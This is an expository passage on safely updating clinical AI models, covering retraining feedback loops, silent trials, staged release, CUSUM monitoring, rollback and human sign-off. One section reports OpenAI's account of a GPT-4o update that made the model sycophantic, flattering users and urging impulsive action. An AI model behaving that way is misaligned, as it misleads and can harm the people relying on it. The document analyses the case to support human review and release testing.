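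In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) criticise the 2020 work for assuming that physicians neglect patients to an unrealistic degree and rigidly follow wrong predictions. They tested whether a model could also degrade because it works. Using records of about 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, they simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. They divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one and applied it to the next. For a chosen share of the correct warnings, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if treatment had worked. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

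Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, the first retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With sensitivity held at 90%, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance stabilised after another retraining or two. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 48% instead of 60%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the shock example.

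The 5% result probably overstates the effect of successful treatment alone, because the simulation also assumed that clinicians would neglect some patients the model called safe. It changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly called safe. If 10% of patients died, warnings would prevent about four or five deaths per 1,000 patients, and neglect would cause about four. The journal version covered a range of conditions, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value after one retraining.

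A model can also damage the data used to train another model, whose developers might not know the first one exists. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a model to predict kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict deaths. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data disappeared, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

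These findings can be reconciled with evidence that retraining helps, such as the study of admissions to Perth Children's Hospital. That study replayed past visits, so the model's predictions could not affect who was admitted. It showed that retraining can correct for changes at a hospital, but it did not test whether retraining is safe once clinicians act on the predictions.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

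Unlike the useful model in the shock example, which appears to get worse, a harmful model can appear to get better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to those a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who would benefit.

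Some made-up figures show how this affects the AUC. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Before the hospital uses the model, everyone receives radiotherapy and the model's AUC is 0.65. Afterwards, the AUC rises to 0.75 because patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy and 20 more of them die.

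Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting. They assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
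| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row of the table. The shock model belongs in the last row, and its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 while it prevented 60 cases of shock. In numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to check for past harm, not to evaluate new models.

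They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, either it changed no treatment decisions or the changes did not affect outcomes. A gate that requires predicted risks to match the live record can therefore reject a prognostic model because it led to treatment changes that improved outcomes.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prophecy worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for certain patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't receive ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts no chance of survival for patients like them. Better ECMO technology might have saved some of those who died, but the new records can't show this because none of them were treated with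 it.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The first step is to record whether clinicians saw the alert, whether they acted on it, and when treatment started. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals promptly set up systems to track patients affected by predictions. If clinicians follow most of a model's alerts and its accuracy seems to fall, the alerts may be prompting treatment that prevents the predicted outcomes.

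These records do not solve the problem by themselves, because excluding patients whom clinicians treated in response to an alert leaves an unrepresentative group. Suppose 100 of the 200 patients with shock alerts look ill at the bedside, and 80 of these would go into shock without treatment, compared with 20 of the other 100. Clinicians treat 90 of those who look ill and 40 of the others. That leaves 70 untreated patients, of whom 20 go into shock. The estimated risk is 29% instead of the true 50%, so a model retrained on these patients would still stop raising alerts.

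Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out such patients and, separately, adding a variable that showed whether clinicians had acted on an earlier prediction. Neither approach fully restored performance, and models tended to rely too heavily on the added variable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that predictions have influenced, which also leaves the model with less to learn from. It points out that patients treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome are especially informative, because they can show whether the prediction was self-fulfilling.

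Causal adjustment is used to estimate the risk patients would have had without treatment. One method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. In the shock example, only 10 of the 100 patients who looked ill went untreated, so each counts ten times. In the other group, 60 of the 100 patients went untreated, so each counts 1.67 times. The 8 cases of shock among the untreated patients in the first group then count as 80, and the 12 in the second count as 20, which gives the correct risk of 100 in 200.

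This weighting works only if someone recorded how ill the patients looked. The estimate is also fragile, because one more case of shock among those 10 patients would raise it by 5 points. If clinicians had treated everyone who looked ill, there would be no untreated patients who looked ill to weight.

Randomly withholding some alerts avoids these assumptions. If the software hid the alert for 10% of flagged patients, those patients would receive the care they would have had without the model. Their outcomes would show the risk the model is meant to predict and how much the alerts help. But in the example, 10 of these 20 patients would go into shock, compared with 4 if clinicians had seen the alerts. Twenty patients are also too few to be useful. Measuring the untreated risk to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 patients, and 30 of them would go into shock because the software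 hid the alert.

Such an experiment is easiest to defend when a model is new and nobody knows whether its alerts help. Once there is good evidence that the alerts prevent shock, hiding them to get better training data would be very hard to justify. A less harmful option would be to withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is most uncertain. That would help the maker set the threshold but reveal little about patients at high risk.

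Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which some clinicians or wards have the model, others do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. The wards without the model also supply records that its alerts have not altered. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can be expensive or unethical, and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial would take too long to run before each monthly update, but one could test the alert system as a whole before monthly updates begin.

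### Recalibrating, retraining or leaving the model alone

Retraining is not the only response to drift. Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks, usually with two numbers:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

If only the prevalence has changed, adjusting *a* may be enough. When pneumothorax goes from 1% to 2% of X-rays, the odds roughly double, so *a* is about 0.7 and *b* stays at 1. Estimating two numbers takes far less data than retraining the whole model. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't make the model lose its ability to read images from one scanner.

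For the same reason, recalibration can't teach the model to read images from a new one. In the Perth study by Williams and colleagues, the model without retraining had a calibration intercept of 0.321, where the ideal is zero. If the intercept was defined in the usual way and *b* was 1, the true odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted. Recalibration could have corrected that error, but not the fall in AUC over the same period.

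Recalibration is no safer than retraining when treatment has prevented some of the outcomes the model predicts. If the maker recalibrated the shock model to records collected while it was in use, the flagged patients' predicted risk would drop from 50% to 20%, and the alerts would stop, as they did after retraining.

The maker therefore needs to know why performance changed before choosing a response. If a hospital has changed its billing codes, the maker should correct the labels. If a new scanner is the cause, the maker should train the model on images from that scanner. If patients are doing better because clinicians act on the alerts, the right response may be to leave the model unchanged.

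Diagnosing every change takes time, and a model that nobody updates can also become unsafe. For the pneumothorax model, scheduled retraining is reasonable if its labels come from the images, because treatment can't change what an earlier X-ray showed. When a model that predicts preventable events becomes less accurate, the hospital should investigate rather than retrain the model automatically. It may have to stop using the model in the meantime, as one hospital did when it temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19.

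## Silent running, staged release and rollback

A held-out test set consists of stored cases, so it cannot show whether a candidate will receive the right images in a working hospital, or what radiologists will do with its flags. To find out, a maker has to run the candidate on live cases, and can do so in stages so that an unexpected failure affects few patients.

### Running a candidate unseen

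Silent running, also called shadow mode, means running a candidate model on live cases without showing its output to clinicians. It is good at revealing differences between stored data and live data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the team ran it silently on new patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidneys and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of cases run silently.

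Live cases also expose faults that have little to do with what a model has learned. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs sent to the heart-imaging models on the PACS-AI platform failed because the exam contained no suitable images. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of a common software library processed images differently, so the same model gave inconsistent results. They now ship each model with ten benchmark exams, and each hospital checks that its installation reproduces the expected predictions.

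To check an update, the maker can run the old and new versions on the same X-rays and have radiologists read only those on which the versions disagree. Suppose a hospital takes 3,000 chest X-rays a month, 30 of which show a pneumothorax. If the versions disagreed as often as they did on the test set, radiologists would have about 110 X-rays to read, which would take less than two hours at a minute each. They would find that the update removed about 76 false alarms and added 30, a clear improvement. But only about four of the 110 X-rays would show a pneumothorax, too few to compare the versions' sensitivity.

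The readers should not see either version's output. The maker should not use the original reports as the correct answers, because radiologists wrote them after seeing the deployed model's flags.

Silent running cannot show how clinicians respond to a model's output, because they don't see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English hospital project that hid its AI's output partly to rule out automation bias. The team used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents, but could not tell from them how much automation bias the system would cause once radiologists saw its output. Silent trials also vary widely and lack clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), so passing one can mean very different things.

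### Releasing to some clinicians first

The next stage is to show the output to a few sites or to a random share of clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of this kind at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the visit record as the clinician writes it. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

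From late January to mid-April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics saw the alerts. The tool ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

Penda used the first month as an induction period and kept adjusting the tool. Staff who sat with clinicians noticed that replies were slow. Earlier testing had not revealed this because response times rose with the number of simultaneous requests. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Clinicians' feedback also helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so alerts about the prescription came too late.

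The most important finding was that clinicians were ignoring alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who did not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell substantially. Silent running would have shown that the alerts were good, but not that clinicians were ignoring them.

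Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians rated written records, which the tool prompted clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial tested the tool and the coaching together. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

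Random assignment separates the effect of an update from anything else that changes at the same time, such as the start of the flu season. For the pneumothorax model, randomly assigning each radiologist to one version would be better than randomly assigning each X-ray, because a radiologist who kept switching between versions could not learn where either tends to fail.

A staged release can easily miss rare failures, however. If an update fails badly on one X-ray in 10,000, a first site that takes 3,000 a month has only a 26% chance of encountering a failure in the first month. A failure on one type of scanner will also go unnoticed if none of the first sites has that scanner.

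Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, releases its updates in stages. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes blinded comparisons of notes from the old and new versions, followed by a release to specially trained early adopters. According to Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026), updates to its models for particular specialties later go to random groups of clinicians. A dashboard compares the versions by their star ratings and by how much clinicians edit the notes.

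These measures are available quickly but are hard to interpret. Clinicians may edit less because the notes are better or because they have stopped reading them closely, and they cannot restore a fact if they don't notice it is missing. Abridge installs updates without notifying clinicians. This avoids disruption, but clinicians who have learned the old version's weaknesses are not warned that those weaknesses may have changed.

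### Adding up errors with a cumulative-sum chart

After full release, the maker still has to notice if the model gets worse. Brady and colleagues say that the need for monitoring grows when a system continues to learn. A monthly percentage is a poor alarm, because with 30 pneumothoraces a month, chance alone often moves the measured sensitivity by 6 points. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence forward from one case to the next, which makes it better at detecting small, persistent changes. For the pneumothorax model, it could work as follows:

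1. Choose an acceptable miss rate and one that would require action. Here they are 13%, the deployed model's rate on the test set, and 26%.
2. Calculate how strongly each result favours the worse rate. A miss adds ln(0.26/0.13) = 0.69 to the score, and a detected pneumothorax adds ln(0.74/0.87) = −0.16. The ratio is about 4 to 1, so the chart can simply add 4 for a miss and subtract 1 for a detection.
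3. Start at zero and update the score after each confirmed pneumothorax, but never let it fall below zero. Otherwise, a long run of good results could hide a new problem.
4. Investigate when the score reaches a limit set in advance, here 16.

In symbols, with w as the points for the latest case:

New score = max(0, old score + w)

Here is a short run, with D for a detected pneumothorax and M for a missed one:

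| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | D | D | M | D | D | M | M | D | D | M | D | M | D | M |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 14 | **18** |

The chart raises an alarm at the 14th case, after six misses. How quickly it does so in general depends on how much worse the model has become:

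| True sensitivity | Average number of pneumothoraces before an alarm | Time at 30 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (no change) | 386 | 13 months |
| 82% | 109 | 3.6 months |
| 74% | 37 | 1.2 months |

A lower limit would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms. With the current limit, a maker that updates every month would usually have replaced the model three times before the chart detected a 5-point loss. If the maker also restarted the chart with each release, it would often miss such a loss. Keeping one chart running across all versions, as well as a separate chart for each, is therefore safer.

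An overall chart would also fail to detect the silent regression on the portable scanner, because that candidate misses only 12% of pneumothoraces overall. A separate chart for the scanner would raise an alarm after an average of about 14 of its pneumothoraces, which would take more than two months at six a month. *KAISEN* (2026) uses CUSUM charts to track differences in a model's performance between groups of patients, but describes this as an initial probe, not a validated monitoring tool.

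A month of unusually difficult cases can also raise the score. A risk-adjusted chart allows for this by adding more points for missing an easy case, such as a large pneumothorax, than for missing a hard one, such as a thin rim of air. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. They warn that rising disagreement could mean the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients has changed, so someone has to investigate each alarm.

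No CUSUM chart can count a miss that nobody has found, and rereading all 3,000 X-rays independently would take 50 hours a month.

### Detecting drift without labels

Some monitors work without labels by checking whether the images themselves have changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. Their software reduced each image to 512 numbers and combined these with a model's predictions for 14 findings. They then used a statistical test to compare recent X-rays with older ones.

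When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the model's average AUC hardly changed, but the drift test detected the change in the X-rays after some delay. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a stable AUC did not show that the model could handle the new disease.

The test needed many images. With samples of 500, it could not detect even a large artificial increase in the share of male patients. With 4,000, it detected the increase only when the researchers replaced 40% of the sample with men. A hospital that takes 3,000 X-rays a month would need about 40 days to collect that many. Sensitivity also varied by age group. The test detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when they used patients over 65.

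Later work has focused on how to interpret alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* examines what a hospital should do when monitoring methods disagree about the same X-rays. A change in the images may be harmless, for example if a new scanner makes them slightly brighter without making the model less accurate. The sensible first response to a drift alarm is therefore to label some recent cases and measure the model's performance on them rather than retrain it.

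### Outcomes that arrive late

Independent readers can label a chest X-ray within days, but some outcomes take much longer to establish. If a model predicts deaths within 30 days, the results for January's patients are not complete until the start of March, by which time a model updated monthly has already changed twice.

As one solution, *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. But an update can improve the earlier outcome without improving the later one. The newer version of Transpara, for example, gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening but not to more interval cancers, which take longer to appear. A monitor that used only cancers found at screening would have shown a large gain.

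The other solution is to release updates less often, so that each version stays in use long enough for monitoring to detect serious harm. This is another reason to update the pneumothorax model quarterly, although even three months would often be too short to detect a 5-point loss in sensitivity.

### Why rollback is harder than it sounds

Rollback means returning to an earlier version after release. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting rollback criteria in advance and applying them when clinical performance falls short, even if an AI judge's scores have improved. On the PACS-AI platform, a model that breaches the limits on bias or calibration goes through another round of silent testing and is rolled back if the problem remains.

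Reinstalling an old model file does not always restore the old performance. Suppose the maker lowered the flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 because the newer pneumothorax model generally gives lower scores. If engineers restore the old model but leave the threshold at 0.3, radiologists will get many more false alarms. Changes to image formats or software libraries can also alter the input the old model receives. The maker therefore needs to store the model, threshold, image processing and software together as one package. If a product depends on another company's language model, the old version of that model may no longer be available.

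The hospital may also have changed since it last used the old version. In the earlier example of a new X-ray machine, rolling back to fix a fault elsewhere would mean missing 30 more of every 200 pneumothoraces imaged on that machine.

Clinicians change their habits too. During the Penda study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they had learned to avoid the problems it flagged. That was a benefit, but users can also learn to rely on a newer model for the cases it handles well. After a rollback, they would trust the older model with the same cases until they relearned its weaknesses.

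Rollback also does not correct the errors a model has already made. If the model's miss rate doubled, the hospital would take about 3,700 X-rays before the CUSUM chart raised an alarm, and the model would miss about ten pneumothoraces among them instead of five. Somebody would need to recheck the X-rays the model had cleared. The maker would also have to decide whether to train the next candidate on feedback about the withdrawn version.

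As a precaution, the previous version can keep running silently after each release. This shows whether it still works on current patients and equipment, and identifies new disagreements for radiologists to review. Abou Mrad and colleagues also advise checking the fallback before release, because switching off a component that blocks unsafe outputs could remove a safeguard.

Zhu recommends giving control of rollback to a separate monitor that does not learn from the feedback that triggered the update. Developers should also report how often rollback happens. If a system never rolls back, either its updates are always good or its monitor does not work, and developers can tell which only by measuring.

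### How automatic the published systems are

No published system takes clinicians' feedback all the way to a new version in patient care without a person being involved. In the systems with the most detailed accounts, software and people divide the work as follows:

| System | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| PACS-AI | Runs models, logs ratings and tracks performance | Audit models before release and review their output |
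| Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's scribe | Writes and scores test notes for each version | Investigate complaints and design fixes |
| AI Consult | Checks visits and logs alerts | Revise prompts and alert levels, and coach clinicians |
| Abridge's scribe | Scores notes and compares ratings and edits | Choose improvements and review notes before release |

PACS-AI collects structured feedback, including corrected labels and redrawn outlines, which developers can use for retraining. Before a model can reach clinicians, it must undergo silent testing and have a completed model label that states its intended use and known failures. An audit found that several models had missing files and that one model's label listed the wrong type of scan. None of the affected models had reached clinical display. Kadoury and colleagues describe the rollback rule but give no example of its use.

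The Canvas Medical team received 107 comments from clinicians over three months in 2025. Eight were about the scribe attributing words to the wrong speaker, for example by recording a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Engineers rewrote the instructions for identifying speakers and switched speech-recognition providers. After that, the team received only two such complaints. Testing each new version of the scribe against the rubrics before release cost about $3,600.

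The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. This suggests that the fixes helped, but there was no comparison group, and the comments came from early adopters who chose when to write. The scribe's jump in test scores also coincided with newer language models, not with fixes based on feedback.

The Canvas Medical comments also show why full automation would be difficult. Shah and colleagues sorted the team's responses into six categories. Several, such as explaining the product to a clinician or adding a feature, did not involve correcting an error in the model. Some problems needed a longer investigation, such as one patient's data appearing in another's record with no clear cause. Software that treated every complaint as a training example would have handled all of these cases badly.

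Other developers also retrain on feedback but keep people involved. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a model that drafts parts of hospital notes. Its developers collected three rounds of feedback over five months at a public hospital, trained a new model to address the weaknesses they found, and released it across the hospital's network after a successful pilot. Heidi Health says in *Fine-tuning a clinical AI model to frontier parity* that it trains its question-answering model on clinicians' choices between pairs of answers. Before each update, clinicians compare answers without knowing their source, and the model must pass a separate safety and quality check.

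Research prototypes come closer to full automation, but not in patient care. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes software that scored its own consultations with simulated patients and turned the lessons into 19 rules, which the developers froze before the final test. The system in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* can approve its own new programs. In the experiment, however, it learned from reference answers to 299 questions, and the developers froze it before testing it on 1,201 others.

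There may be loops that are more automatic than the publicly described ones. Abridge says that a model "earns its way" to general release by consistently outperforming the baseline on its dashboard, but does not say whether a person makes the final decision. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

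## What human sign-off adds

One way to keep people involved in the update loop is sign-off, a named person's decision, on stated evidence, to release a candidate.

The person signing off on an update reviews a specific candidate model and can look at its errors together. A radiologist checking individual flags may notice one of the 12 pneumothoraces that the candidate newly misses and correct that report, but can't tell that the other 11 came from the same portable scanner. A committee that approves monthly retraining in January has judged the plan but hasn't seen the candidate that passes the gate in June.

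The person who signs off may work for the maker, which decides whether to release a version, or for the hospital, which decides whether to install it. A board can also decide by vote, but then each member can more easily assume that someone else has read the evidence.

### What a reviewer can judge

A reviewer can ask whether the metric still suits the way clinicians use the model. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual threshold for acceptable performance, but when the oversight committee asked how often its flags were correct, they learned that most were wrong. Nobody had asked for that figure before, although a gate could easily have calculated it.

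A person also needs to judge how much new errors matter. The gate counts the scanner candidate's 14 new finds and 12 new misses as a gain of two. A radiologist who looked at the images might decide that the new misses, which were in intensive care, matter more than the new finds elsewhere.

Someone who knows the wards can find out whether the data have changed for a bad reason, while the gate's scores would look the same either way. If rejected flags double in a month, the model may have got worse, or one ward may have started rejecting flags on patients who already have chest drains. If a model that predicts shock seems to give more false alerts, clinicians may be preventing the shock it predicts.

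Finally, a real gain may be too small to be worth disrupting users. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that a statistically significant improvement does not necessarily benefit patients and may add to over-testing. In a hospital with 30 pneumothoraces a month, a half-percentage-point gain in sensitivity finds one more about every seven months, but every radiologist has to relearn where the model tends to fail.

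Once a reviewer has noticed a problem, the maker can often add a test for it to the gate. Reviewers are therefore most useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to measure yet.

### Reviewing every update

Kelly and colleagues preferred periodic updates, each released after a full evaluation of its clinical significance, to continuous ones. One reason to review every update is that a single release changes how the model reads every later X-ray at every hospital that installs it. Another is that any of the assumptions behind the test-score gate can fail even in a month when the score rises. A person who has to sign off on an update and give a reason has some motive to look for such failures.

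Human review keeps patients on the worse model while a good update waits, but this does little harm when the update is small and routine. For a hospital with 30 pneumothoraces a month, delaying a one-point gain in sensitivity by a week leads to about 0.07 more missed cases. A bad update that lowered sensitivity by 5 points would miss about five extra cases before the CUSUM chart raised an alarm. On these figures, a week's review is worthwhile if it stops at least one such bad update in every 80 or so reviewed. If the typical update gained 7 points, as the one for the new X-ray machine did, the review would have to stop one in 11. Delay is therefore a stronger objection when the deployed model is already failing.

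Another objection is that reviewers defer to passing test results. Radiologists often follow a wrong suggestion about a single image, and a reviewer may be just as reluctant to disagree with a candidate model that has passed every test. Sign-off would then add only reassurance. *Model Review* (2023) cites a stronger version of this argument by the researcher Ben Green, who says that human oversight can make faulty models seem legitimate without fixing their faults.

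Frequent small updates also take up reviewers' attention. The scanner candidate changed the answer on 90 test cases. Reading them at a minute each would take an hour and a half, which is manageable for one model. A hospital with 40 models, each updated monthly, would have 480 decisions a year, or about two every working day, and 720 hours of reading if each update took as long to review.

### Automatic approval between expert reviews

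Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise because their approval policies can't limit errors indefinitely. Human experts would do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, and the maker would use an automatic policy in between to release modifications quickly. The researchers offer this as an example and did not simulate it.

A review held only every two years can take weeks, which would give experts time to question the gate itself, including its metric, its margins and the labels in its test set. They could also check for bio-creep by comparing the current model with the one from two years earlier.

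Under automatic approval, an error that the gate's metrics don't capture could last for two years. Suppose the scanner candidate went into use just after a review, and later updates didn't fix the fault. With six pneumothoraces a month on the portable scanner, the model would miss about 43 more of them by the next review than the old version would have. A separate CUSUM chart for that scanner would typically raise an alarm after about four extra misses. Automatic approval for two years is reasonable only if somebody is monitoring the groups in which a failure would do most harm.

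The maker can also hold a review early, for example when a hospital installs new equipment or a chart triggers an alarm. If the pneumothorax model changes quarterly, there are only eight updates between reviews, so a person can check each one as well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents an example from outside medicine, in which an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

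The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably added to the problem, because users can prefer agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update.

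OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case supports human review because people noticed something the tests had missed. The user trial was also a poor independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings the company had added to training. A model that had learned to please users would likely do well in it.

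But people also decided to release the update. OpenAI had reviewers, and their doubts were too vague to outweigh the figures. The company's account does not include how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so a rule that always followed their instincts might block many good ones. OpenAI also wrote the account a week after the release, when it was clear which warning had mattered.

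Monitoring after release revealed the problem in only two days, but a hospital could not count on detecting one that quickly. Ordinary users could see the sycophancy in conversation, whereas a missed pneumothorax may stay hidden, and a CUSUM chart can take months to detect a small loss of sensitivity.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. This gives testers' doubts more weight in the decision. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, so that detecting the next sycophantic update need not depend on a tester's instinct.

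### How well people review changes

No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers catch a bad update to a clinical model. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports survey data on who is accountable for evaluation in US hospitals. Of those using predictive AI in 2024, 66% said that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one accountable body. Sharing responsibility can increase scrutiny, but it can also lead each body to rely on the others.

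The same survey found that 82% of these hospitals had checked at least some models for accuracy. After introducing models, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of them, but only 58% had done so for all or most. The results are self-reported, about half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and the figures do not show how often a committee rejected a model.

Committees may also pay less attention to updates than to new products. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost every health system now has a process for evaluating a tool before launch, but that it is harder to find out who checks the tool eighteen months later. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues describe an exception, a steering committee at University of Wisconsin Health that oversees tools from the first assessment through continuous monitoring in use.

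Duke University (2024) convened six health systems with established AI governance and found that this work took a lot of resources in all of them. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, most hospitals lack the trained staff and infrastructure to supervise AI continually. A maker therefore can't assume that its customers will catch errors that its own reviewers miss.

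There is more evidence on ordinary software. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes examined, and that some boards had rejected none. The FCA suggested that boards may be doing more "flight control" than assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021).

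A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. Pinsent Masons gives the failure rate of major changes as 3.8%, so most of them deserved approval. A board that approved 20 typical changes would have a 46% chance of seeing none fail, but one that approved 200 would almost certainly see some fail. Emergency changes, which can skip the usual checks, failed only 1.5% of the time, though the FCA thought firms might be more alert to risk in an emergency.

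DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slows delivery. It found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches. The FCA, by contrast, found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year.

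Both findings are correlations. Firms with settled governance may be better run in other ways, and firms with many failures may add boards in response. DORA still recommends that each change be approved by a colleague who didn't write it but is close enough to the work to understand it, supported by automatic tests. For a clinical model, this suggests using a radiologist who knows the product and reads the cases rather than a large committee that sees a summary.

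Using AI reviewers instead of people would save time, but current models are poor at the similar task of judging whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half correct and half wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the strict reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These were programming tasks, and the reviewers had limited information, but the results don't support replacing the person who signs off with an AI reviewer.

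### A sign-off that can fail a candidate

The reviewer needs to be someone who did not help build the candidate and does not report to anyone who did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, lists other conditions for effective review. Reviewers must be able to do the task unaided, have enough time and information, and record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation.

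For the pneumothorax model, the reviewer could read the cases that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong, alongside the errors that the candidate corrected, and record an opinion of the candidate before seeing the gate's result. This works only if the reviewer also receives some failed candidates, because otherwise they would know that every candidate sent to them had passed. The cases should come from the tuning data or from silent running, so that the test set stays sealed.

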